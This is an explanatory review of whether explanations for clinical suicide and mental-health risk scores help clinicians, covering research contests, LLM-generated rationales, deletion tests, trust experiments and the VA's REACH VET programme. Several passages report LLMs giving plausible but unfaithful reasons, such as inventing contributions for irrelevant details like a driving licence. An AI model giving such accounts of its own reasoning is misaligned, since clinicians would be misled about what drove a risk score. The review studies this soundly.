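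In their announcement for 2026, the CLPsych organisers shifted the emphasis again, towards the states of mind that lead up to a change. Teams had to label each post with detailed elements of emotion, behaviour, thought and desire, identify moments when a person's state changed, and summarise what led to them. The system in Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, was the best at labelling elements, with an F1 score of 0.442 compared with 0.247 for the organisers' baseline. F1 combines the share of reported elements that were real with the share of real elements that were reported. LLMs tended to report too many elements. In the posts the team used for checking, the annotators had found 292, and one run of one LLM reported 555.

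The team's hardest task was to describe patterns of decline and recovery that recur across people, and to submit the posts that supported them. Human judges gave the team zero both for how well the posts supported the patterns and for how often the patterns recurred.

Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026) report the opposite in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*. They came 12th of 17 at labelling elements, but their summaries had some of the best consistency scores in the contest. They wrote the summaries with a small, older LLM and a simple prompt borrowed from the previous year, and were surprised by how well this worked. They warn that good automatic scores don't guarantee a clinically faithful summary, since an LLM may leave out important evidence or add plausible claims that the posts don't support.

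Faithful here means true to the patient's text rather than to the model, so a system can be faithful without producing a risk score. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to turn hospital discharge summaries into dated timelines and then into short chronological summaries, linked so that a reader can check the events behind a summary. The system extracted 15,891 events from 52 discharge summaries, and clinicians' review led to 629 corrections, about 4% of the events or 12 per patient.

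A timeline like this could be good to show beside a risk score, provided the screen presented it as the patient's recent history. Labelling it "reasons for this score" would be a claim the system cannot support.

### Asking an LLM for its reasons

An LLM can read a patient's record, give a risk score and write a paragraph of reasons for the score in one reply. The paragraph looks more like an explanation than a SHAP chart does, but nothing in the way the LLM produces it ensures that it gives the real basis for the score.

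To train *MentaLLaMA* to explain its answers, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) collected 105,000 samples of social media posts and text messages that other researchers had already labelled, for example as showing depression or not. They gave ChatGPT each post with its label and asked it to write an explanation. Then they trained LLaMA2, an LLM, to produce similar answers. MentaLLaMA therefore learned from reasons that ChatGPT wrote to fit labels it had been given.

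Each answer also gives the label before the reasoning. An LLM chooses each word based on the words before it, so the written reasoning can't have influenced the label. The reasoning might still describe what did influence the label, but the training didn't particularly encourage the model to do this.

Yang and colleagues checked the explanations thoroughly, but they did not test whether the stated reasons had produced the answer. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was nearly always right, which shows that the explanations supported their labels. Three doctoral students in psychology also rated 200 of MentaLLaMA's own explanations from 0 to 3 for consistency, reliability, professional quality and overall value, and the average was above 2.2 on each. A reader would probably find these explanations convincing. Yang and colleagues say that the model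 is only for non-clinical research.

If an LLM's reasons were the real basis of its score, facts with no bearing on the risk should not change the score. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested this on scores for the risk that a patient will need to go into hospital. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 relevant details such as diagnosis, age and sleep. Then they added up to 50 irrelevant details, five at a time, including eye colour, favourite season and whether the person picks up litter. Four LLMs scored every version under four differently worded prompts, and each request was repeated five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

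Panda and colleagues measured how far the average score for a patient moved from the score based on the 15 relevant details. The results differed between models more than the paper's summary suggests. By the usual standard of statistical significance, scores moved further as irrelevant details accumulated under all four prompts with GPT-4o mini, three with Llama 3.3, two with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, and the total falls to 8 by the stricter standard they set because they were running many tests.

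The biggest shift came with the first five irrelevant details. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that even a little clutter is harmful, but they counted movement in either direction as instability, so random variation between runs would also produce a jump at the first step. The steady growth afterwards is better evidence, but it is missing in the other six combinations.

The wording of the prompt also affected how stable the scores were. On average, they were most stable when the prompt told the LLM to act as a clinical expert and least stable when it asked for a formal argument from cause to effect. A developer who wants well-reasoned explanations might easily ask for such an argument.

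The LLMs' reasons were stranger than their scores. The prompts asked how much each detail contributed, and the LLMs gave reasons for nearly every one. One added 0.5 for a driving licence, calling it a "potential barrier to accessing care or maintaining independence". Being bilingual lowered the score by 0.5 because it was said to protect the mind and keep people connected. Giving blood lowered it by 0.2, and using public transport raised it by 0.1. Some of these contributions were as large as those for age or even diagnosis, and their size and direction varied from patient to patient.

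Panda and colleagues point out that they can't say whether the LLMs based their scores on driving licences, because they had no means of checking whether the reported contributions matched the real ones. The licence might have had no effect on an LLM's score, and the LLM might have made up a contribution because the prompt asked for one. The patients were also invented, so there were no outcomes to show which scores were right, and stronger LLMs than these four are now available. The study gives good grounds for distrusting an LLM's own account of what contributed to its score, but it doesn't show what the scores depended on.

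A diabetes study suggests one thing that written reasons for a risk score are likely to omit. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four LLMs the details of 768 women and asked whether each was at high or low risk of diabetes. The researchers could use the LLMs' internal activity to separate the women who developed diabetes from the others about as well as conventional models can (AUROC about 0.83), so the LLMs had picked up the relevant information.

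The researchers then told the LLMs, in three different wordings, how much worse it would be to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse. The LLMs should have answered "high" more readily as missed cases became worse, and less readily as false alarms did. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording did both. The others often reacted to the size of the number regardless of which mistake it described.

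Clinics face the same choice when they set a threshold for suicide risk. Someone might tell an LLM that missing an attempt is 20 times worse than a false alarm, and find that this changes which patients are flagged in ways nobody intended. The on-screen explanation would describe the patient's history, but probably not the wording of an instruction the clinician never saw, even if that wording had put the patient over the threshold.

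### Deleting the evidence to see whether the score moves

A simple way to test a reason that quotes or cites part of the record is to delete the cited passage, run the model again and see whether the score changes.

Suppose an LLM gives a patient a risk of 8% and cites a sentence about a discharge three weeks ago. A tester runs the full record ten times, because an LLM's answers can vary, and the average is 8%. Without the cited sentence, the average is 7.8%. The tester then restores it and deletes an uncited sentence of similar length, which says that the patient has started drinking every evening. The average falls to 3%. The discharge is real and clinically important, so a therapist would have accepted it as the reason for the score. But the score depended on the drinking, so the explanation was unfaithful.

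The second deletion is a control, since removing any sentence might move the score a little, but removing the cited one should move it more. Testers can also give the model only the cited passages. If the score stays near 8%, those passages are enough to account for it, but if it falls sharply, the explanation has left something out.

Deleting a piece of evidence may leave the score unchanged even when the explanation is faithful, if the record repeats that evidence. The discharge may also appear in a medication list and in a letter to the family doctor, so the tester would have to remove all three mentions. When facts work together, the effect of a deletion can also differ from the attribution. In the SHAP example, deleting the earlier attempt would lower the log-odds by 2.2, although the attribution gave it only 1.6. Both figures are correct, since 2.2 is the effect of removing the attempt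 from this particular record and 1.6 is an average over different orders of adding the facts.

The logistic regression passes the test automatically, because removing a fact removes its weight from the sum. For the other methods, a developer could run the test on every flag and show only the passages that changed the score. That would take a few dozen extra runs per patient, which is little computation for a weekly list like HealthPartners'. The process would resemble Liu and Yang's audits but examine one patient's explanation instead of the whole model.

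Yang and colleagues did not run this kind of test on MentaLLaMA's explanations, and Panda and colleagues leave it to future work to verify what their LLMs reported. The 2024 CLPsych contest couldn't have included such a test, because human experts assigned the risk levels, and deleting text would not have changed them.

Passing the test shows that a passage mattered to the model, but the model may still have misread it. If a model misread "not feeling suicidal", as GGzE's software did, and cited that sentence as a sign of risk, deleting it would lower the score, so the explanation would count as faithful.

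## Whether showing evidence improves clinicians' trust and decisions

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if clinicians make better decisions with it than with the score alone. Researchers have rarely tested this. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which fewer than 1% of papers on explaining AI included any study with people. Many of the studies that do involve clinicians ask whether they like an explanation or trust the system, which doesn't show what they would do with a patient.

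### Liking, trusting and relying

A clinician likes an explanation if it seems clear or useful, and trusts a system if they are willing to depend on it. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so there are four possible cases:

| | Clinician follows the system | Clinician overrules the system |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Good decision | Clinician loses the benefit of good advice |
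| System is wrong | Clinician adopts the system's mistake | Good decision |

More trust improves the decisions of clinicians who ignore good advice but worsens the decisions of those who accept bad advice. Suppose a system makes 100 yes/no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Persuasive reasons make all 100 look sensible, while reasons that help clinicians judge each recommendation make the 20 mistakes easier to notice.

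| What the clinician sees | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 100 |
| Persuasive reasons | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 71 of 100 |
| Revealing reasons | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 84 of 100 |

The clinician follows 85 recommendations with the persuasive reasons and 72 with the revealing ones, so the persuasive display would probably score higher in a survey of trust, even though it leads to the worst decisions. In general, if the system is right with probability *p*, and showing reasons raises the rate of following right advice by *a* and wrong advice by *b*, decisions improve only when *p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*. Here the persuasive reasons raise the share of correct decisions by 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 when the advice is right and lower it by 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 when the advice is wrong.

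The four cases are harder to apply to suicide risk, because a 5% score isn't wrong just because the patient makes no attempt. Here a score is wrong if it depends on a mistaken entry or is far from the patient's real risk for another reason a clinician could discover.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Failing to act may be the bigger danger with risk scores, because the Mental Health Research Network's model misses more than half of suicide attempts at the 95th-percentile cutoff. Reasons that appear only beside flags can't help clinicians with the cases the model misses.

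### What clinicians like to read

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, built a system that reads transcripts of diagnostic interviews and classifies young people as healthy or at high risk of psychosis. An LLM summarises what the person said about each type of symptom, a classifier makes a prediction from the summaries, and SHAP estimates how much each part of the summaries contributed to that prediction. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated seven ways of presenting the result, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

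| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with words coloured by their influence | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| The most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Short narrative about one symptom | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |
| Narratives about several symptoms | 4.21 |

The experts clearly preferred sentences and narratives to isolated words, but the differences among the four highest-rated formats were small enough to be due to chance. Some wanted even shorter text, in bullet points.

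The popular narratives reflect the classifier's workings less directly than the unpopular word charts, because a second LLM writes the narratives from passages that SHAP has picked out. An automatic check found that the source text contradicted 6.76% of the statements in these narratives. The experts rated how understandable the formats were, but nobody asked them to find such mistakes.

The experts also did not have to tell a right classification from a wrong one. In one version of the system, the classifier wrongly placed about a fifth of healthy people in the high-risk group. The system would write a narrative for those people too, perhaps with a quotation about guilt or suspicion, and a clinician might find it just as readable. The questionnaire told the experts that the system was more than 90% accurate. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 84% of the transcripts came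 from people labelled high-risk, so a program that always answered "high risk" would have been 84% accurate.

### When explanations change trust

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, individually interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for a Danish online therapy service. The model uses questionnaire answers and background facts to estimate whether an applicant needs the treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It does not predict suicide. The psychologists read the records of four invented patients, ran the model and thought aloud about the results.

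The screen showed each treatment's probability as a shape that spread out more when the prediction was less certain. To measure this uncertainty, the program ran the model 100 times, randomly switching off 5% of it each time. Two charts listed the facts for and against the chosen treatment. The model also combined each questionnaire's answers into a total, much like those the psychologists already used.

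The psychologists valued all three features. They often confused the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes without trouble. One said that a case with overlapping shapes should go to the whole team. The lists of facts for and against a treatment resembled their own way of reasoning.

Showing the evidence sometimes helped psychologists notice something they had missed. One fictional patient feared bridges and heights but had low scores on every questionnaire. Several psychologists overlooked his statement that he had a phobia until the explanation pointed to it. "Oh, didn't see that", one said. But another noticed the possibility from the prediction alone, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the explanation.

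They trusted the model to send clear cases to an interview but not to diagnose anyone or turn anyone away, and they wanted to know that it took suicide risk into account. All five disliked that it ignored what applicants had written in their own words.

One psychologist came to trust the model more because "I agree with it, or it agrees with me". Their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right, since both relied on the same questionnaires. The psychologists had no figures for the model's accuracy, and several said they would want them before using it. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias, and that psychologists less favourable to AI might have read the same screen more critically. They did not test whether the psychologists would notice a wrong prediction.

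Explanations can also lower trust. In *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust of Mental Health Professionals*, De Oliveira, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with Boamente, a Brazilian system that uses an LLM to look for suicidal thoughts in what people type on their phones. Mental health professionals who saw explanations of its classifications were more critical of them, while those who saw none trusted the system too much. The quality of the explanations and reports of misclassified texts also affected trust. A short educational session about AI had no significant effect, which is discouraging for Brown and colleagues' proposal to train clinicians to use explained flags.

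Becoming more critical is an improvement if it leads professionals to reject misclassifications, but not if they come to doubt correct classifications just as much. A trust rating can't show which has happened.

The same problem affects most of the research outside mental health. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust, none of them in mental health. Explanations raised trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two. All ten studies had a moderate or higher risk of bias, and none tried to work out how much trust was warranted.

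One of the ten studies tested a system that advised 41 practitioners on chemotherapy prescriptions. The practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. In earlier interviews, the same researchers had found that some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, and others used them to confirm what they already thought. The researchers proposed remedies that included asking clinicians to confirm a decision before it takes effect and showing them a recommendation that challenges their assumptions.

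In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust in the software's diagnoses by about 18%. The software also displayed its confidence in each diagnosis, but clinicians' average trust was almost the same for high-confidence diagnoses (6.95) and low-confidence ones (6.96). They trusted the software much more when they agreed with it (7.55) than when they did not (4.8). The Danish psychologists said they would examine uncertain cases more closely, and they might, but the melanoma results are a reason to check what clinicians do in practice.

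Clinicians' stated trust can also differ from their actions. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Choosing antidepressants with right and wrong advice

The best evidence about decisions in mental health comes from an experiment on prescribing. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 American clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each chose an antidepressant for 17 descriptions of patients with depression. Five descriptions came with no advice, and the other 12 came with a recommendation that the clinicians believed was from a machine-learning model. The researchers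 had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong.

Five experts in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), and a clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose. Recommendations came without an explanation or with one of three kinds. One was a feature list, which showed four details from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation. Another was a set of prescribing rules, which gave experts' advice for such a patient, such as preferring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia. The third was a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on diagnostic codes, to test whether the mere presence of an explanation had an effect.

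| Explanation shown | Accuracy with a right recommendation | Accuracy with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without a recommendation and 0.384 on average with a correct one, a difference that could be due to chance. Incorrect recommendations lowered the score to 0.299, which is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the explanations significantly changed decisions when the advice was correct.

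When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored lowest with the feature list (0.262), and only this result was significantly below their unaided score. Jacobs and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can make over-reliance worse. That may be true, but wrong advice also lowered scores when it came without an explanation (0.298), and the difference between the two results is well within the margin of error. The results support the weaker conclusion that the feature list did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. This matters for risk scores because the hospital clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' focus groups asked for a list of top risk factors.

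The clinicians lost far more by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. They would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation, but they averaged 0.356 across the cases with advice, almost the same as without it. The explanations did not solve this problem. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

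Some of this apparent under-reliance may be reasonable disagreement. Doctors often have several acceptable antidepressants to choose from, and the five experts all came from the north-eastern United States. The researchers also attributed each recommendation to a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable any of them was.

The clinicians' ratings would not have revealed any of these problems. Their confidence was about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones. Among the wrong ones, they rated those with a feature list most helpful, though this too could be due to chance.

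The pattern is similar in diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They felt somewhat more confident when using the software, but their confidence did not track whether its suggestions were correct.

### Whether reasons reveal a biased model

Regulators have suggested explanations as a safeguard against faulty software. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw predictions from an ordinary model for three patients and from a deliberately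 biased model for three others. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations.

Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point improvement from explaining the biased model was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Those explanations might therefore have reduced accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

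The explanations were heatmaps that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant details such as low bone density. To notice the fault, a clinician had to work out that the model was reacting to age. Cinà and colleagues' distinction between images and records suggests that the fault would be much easier to notice if health-record software listed "aged 80 or over" as its main reason. But the feature lists in the antidepressant experiment were also in plain words, and they did not help.

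*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the software's advice was correct. Anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would therefore improve their decisions, including a persuasive explanation that would mislead them when the advice was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

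Wrong AI advice can make clinicians' decisions much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An explanation that helped clinicians recognise even some of these mistakes would be more useful than one that slightly improved their use of good advice.

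### Reasons written by an LLM

Using an LLM to turn a risk score into a fluent paragraph, as Kandala and colleagues propose, may remove inconsistencies that would otherwise alert readers to a problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help, and their reliance on it depended on the content of its explanations, particularly on whether these contained inconsistencies. A therapist who reads that a patient has "no previous attempts" and, two lines later, that a past overdose raised the score has good reason to check the record. If a developer polishes the paragraph until it is consistent, the therapist loses that warning, even though the score may be no better.

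Doctors can follow an LLM even when it is wrong. The review for psychologists reports a randomised trial in which doctors using an advanced LLM for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions over contrary information. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that confident, fluent language could worsen this bias but notes that the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

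No published trial seems to have compared mental health clinicians' decisions about patients with and without an LLM's written reasons for a risk score. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* describes the evidence on over-reliance in psychiatry as limited. Most of what we know about risk scores with explanations therefore comes from other tasks, and often from invented patients.

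### What a decisive trial would compare

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that randomised how a suicide-risk score appeared in real care. At check-in, the model estimated each neurology patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. When the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly showed either a pop-up alert with an icon or the icon alone. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk at 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and at 12 of 307 with only the icon (4%).

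The form of the alert alone made a tenfold difference, so a trial of supporting evidence would have to keep everything else on the screen the same. One group would see only the score, and another would see the same score with the dated record entries behind it. A third group could see the score with an uninformative panel, like the placebo in the antidepressant experiment, to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of a more elaborate screen. Randomising clinicians would be better than randomising patients, because a clinician who has seen the reasons for some flags will start to guess the reasons for others.

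The trial should measure completed actions. At Vanderbilt, clinicians shown the pop-up decided to assess 121 times, but reviewers found a documented assessment in only 63 of the notes. For a suicide flag, the relevant actions are asking the Columbia questions, writing a safety plan, arranging follow-up, and overruling the flag for a recorded reason. If showing evidence raised the share of flagged patients with a completed assessment from 40% to 50%, a trial would need about 390 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and somewhat more because patients of the same clinician tend to get similar care. Detecting a reduction in suicide attempts would take many thousands of patients.

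The trial also needs cases in which the score is wrong, because more assessments don't necessarily mean better decisions. Mistakes in real records are probably too rare for this. Suppose 5% of flags depend on a mistaken entry, and showing evidence raises the share of these flags that clinicians overrule from 30% to 50%. Detecting that increase would take about 90 such flags per group, or about 1,800 flags per group overall. Researchers could plant mistakes instead, but they can't put a false suicide attempt in a real patient's record. They would have to use invented records, which the same clinicians could review in separate sessions.

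The invented records should contain several kinds of planted problem:

- A flag caused by a wrong entry, which clinicians ought to overrule.
- A correct flag whose reasons look irrelevant, such as middle age or heart disease. Brown and colleagues expect clinicians to dismiss flags like these, and if they do, showing evidence has a cost that a test with only wrong flags would miss.
- A patient with no flag because the record lacks an important fact, to test whether the absence of a flag reassures clinicians too much.

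Studies still need real patients, because clinicians may read an invented record more carefully than they would read a real one during a busy clinic. Real outcomes also show whether the score was right. The Vanderbilt model gave its 561 patients an average risk of about 3.4%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days. The researchers found none in the records. Attempts treated elsewhere might not appear there, but the estimates were probably much too high for these clinics, as the OxSATS estimates were in Oxford.

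The trial planned by Stumbo and colleagues will compare suicide attempts per 1,000 visits before and after clinics in three health systems start using the Network's flag, with the clinics starting in random order. It tests the flag against usual care but doesn't vary the evidence shown with it, so if attempts don't fall, researchers won't know whether showing reasons would have helped. Once every clinic has the flag, the health systems could test this by showing the reasons in a randomly chosen half of the clinics.

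## Whether black-box scores are what delays adoption

Arguments for showing evidence often claim that mental health services would already be using risk scores and LLMs widely if clinicians could see the reasons behind them. Settling this requires records of what health services adopted, how quickly, and what got in the way, not just surveys of what clinicians would like.

### Where the claim of delay comes from

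In their paper on the CLPsych 2024 contest, Jeon and colleagues write that unreliability has "significantly delayed the practical use of LLMs in clinical settings". A reader could easily think they mean opacity, because the paper is about interpretability and they blame a lack of it in the abstract for the tools' limited usefulness to clinicians. But just before the sentence about delay, they describe earlier systems as black boxes and credit other researchers with making them easier to interpret. They then write that LLMs are still often unreliable or inconsistent, perhaps because their knowledge of mental health is too limited. They repeat the claim when discussing their own system's mistakes, this time naming the "lack of reliability" as the problem.

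An LLM that gives the same patient a 3% risk in the morning and 9% in the afternoon is unreliable, even if it gives reasons both times. A logistic regression with a hidden formula is opaque, but it gives the same answer every time. Showing reasons may help a clinician notice that a system is unreliable, but it doesn't make it more reliable.

Both times, Jeon and colleagues cite Malhotra and Jindal (2024), *XAI Transformer based Approach for Interpreting Depressed and Suicidal User Behavior*. "XAI" is short for explainable AI, and the paper presents a method for explaining a model's classifications of social media users. That method can't measure a delay in adoption, which would require finding out when clinics planned to start using a system, when they did start, and what held them up. There had also been little time for a delay, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and Jeon and colleagues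 were writing in 2024.

The claim might still be true, but the citation doesn't support it. Kandala and colleagues, who do blame opacity, say the gap between laboratory and clinic persists despite explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, which are now about ten years old. If hidden reasons were the main obstacle, these tools should have narrowed the gap. Kandala and colleagues say the explanations don't suit clinicians. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a supporter can blame any failure on the format of the explanation.

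### The US veterans' programme

The largest known use of a suicide-risk score is REACH VET, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Every month a program scores patients who have used the VA's health service in the past two years and lists the 0.1% with the highest scores at each facility. It identified 98,814 veterans between February 2017 and June 2021, according to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. By September 2025 the total was over 130,000, according to VA testimony to lawmakers reported by Government Executive (2025).

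VA researchers began work on their model in 2013 and published a version with 381 variables in September 2015. The Harvard professor Ronald Kessler then helped to cut it to 61 variables, using the same family of penalised regressions as the Mental Health Research Network. The VA ran a pilot in late 2016 and introduced the programme nationally in early 2017, about 18 months after the first publication. The Network published its model in 2018, tried it in two pilots and was still planning its randomised trial in 2025. Both models are regressions with published predictors, so opacity can't explain why only the VA's came into national use.

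The VA had advantages that few health systems share. It employs its clinicians, runs a single record system and has national data on deaths. Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that David Shulkin, then head of the VA's health service, asked staff to put the model into practice as soon as possible.

According to GAO, a coordinator at each facility opens the list on a dashboard, finds a clinician for each veteran and notifies that clinician. The clinician then reviews the veteran's record for gaps in care, contacts the veteran to explain the raised statistical risk and discuss extra help, and writes a note. The clinician isn't required to find out why the model picked the veteran, although one who reads the whole record may be able to guess. Explaining the risk seems to have been the hardest step to carry out. By one count,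 only 7% of clinicians told the veteran about it.

Staff did respond to the list, and they responded more over time. The VA researcher McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, gives these figures:

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the notice | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
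| Staff tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Share of attempts that reached the veteran | 74% | 71% | 89% |

The model kept its 61 variables throughout, while the VA trained staff, gave them templates for their notes and tracked every step on the dashboard. These measures are the more likely causes of the rise. The figures don't measure whether clinicians trusted the scores, since an employee may complete a required step without believing in it. They do show that a health system can get clinicians to act on a list that gives no reasons.

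### What the programme achieved

Measuring the programme's effect is difficult because many veterans reach the list just after a crisis and would have improved anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, therefore compared the change among veterans on the list with the change among veterans just below the cutoff, whom the programme did not contact. Among veterans on the list, the share with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points between the six months before they entered it and the six months after. Among those just below the cutoff, it fell by 4 points, a difference of 6 points.

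The researchers then applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. The veterans it would have listed also improved by 4 points more than those just below the cutoff, so 2 of the 6 points might be due to the programme.

Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Such a large change calls for caution, because the groups differed only slightly in age and sex. Attempts had also been following slightly different trends in the groups before the model selected anyone.

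Veterans on the list also had fewer psychiatric admissions and completed more outpatient appointments. Among those with no safety plan in the previous two years, 16.8% got one within six months, compared with 12.8% of the equivalent group before the programme.

The evaluation found no reduction in deaths, and neither did a longer follow-up. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, used the same kind of comparison on 266,246 observations. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower figure means fewer suicides with the programme. The ratio was 1.18 at 6 months, 1.25 at 12 months and 0.92 at 24 months, and all three differences could be due to chance. The 24-month result is compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to a quarter more. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million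 patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

The model also predicts deaths poorly. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* gives it a positive predictive value of 0.05% for suicide and reports that it missed 98.1% of the patients who died. A list of one patient in a thousand could never include most of those who die, and the veterans on it are still at many times the average risk. But Kessler told Government Executive that a different model, applied to recently hospitalized veterans, would find three times as many of those who go on to die by suicide for the same money.

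The VA introduced this model nationally and kept it for eight years. That is hard to explain if poor accuracy delays adoption, just as it is if opacity does.

### Criticism of the variables, and the new version

The most damaging public criticism of REACH VET was about which variables the model used. An investigation reported in The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence* found that being divorced or widowed raised a man's score but not a woman's. The model also ignored military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both of which are associated with a higher risk of suicide among women veterans. About one in three women tell VA screeners that they experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men.

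Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, replied that the agency had considered sexual trauma and left it out because other variables predicted suicide better. That may well be true of veterans as a whole. But 93% of the people in the 2021 evaluation were men, so a variable that mattered a lot for women could add almost nothing to the model's overall accuracy. Reporting results separately for women would have exposed the problem.

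The VA began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It counts sexual trauma and partner violence and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). It is also harder to understand. The old version had 61 variables, which a patient person could have read through. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises the study behind the new one, which used records of more than 7 million veterans and combined several models with 650 predictors, too many for anyone to follow.

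The VA responded to its critics by adopting better variables and a more opaque model, and it kept using the model everywhere. Journalists had been able to criticize the earlier model because documents listed its 61 variables, which is a good argument for publishing what a model uses. It is a weaker argument for showing reasons beside each patient's name, because a clinician looking at one woman's score would see the facts that raised it but not that the model left out rape.

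### What staff at the VA complained about

Officials at all seven VA facilities where GAO held interviews said they already knew most of the veterans on their lists. The lists also repeated many names. Of 351,234 entries up to June 2021, 72% were for veterans whom the model had listed before, and it listed more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. The HealthPartners case managers also had this problem. The VA had partly dealt with it by not requiring staff to repeat the outreach every month.

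Yet 76% of the veterans had no high-risk flag on their record when the model first picked them. Staff add that flag separately from the model. The two findings are compatible, because a therapist can see a veteran every week without judging him to be at high risk. One official thought the programme helped most with people such as newly diagnosed cancer patients, who came to hospital often but had no contact with mental health staff.

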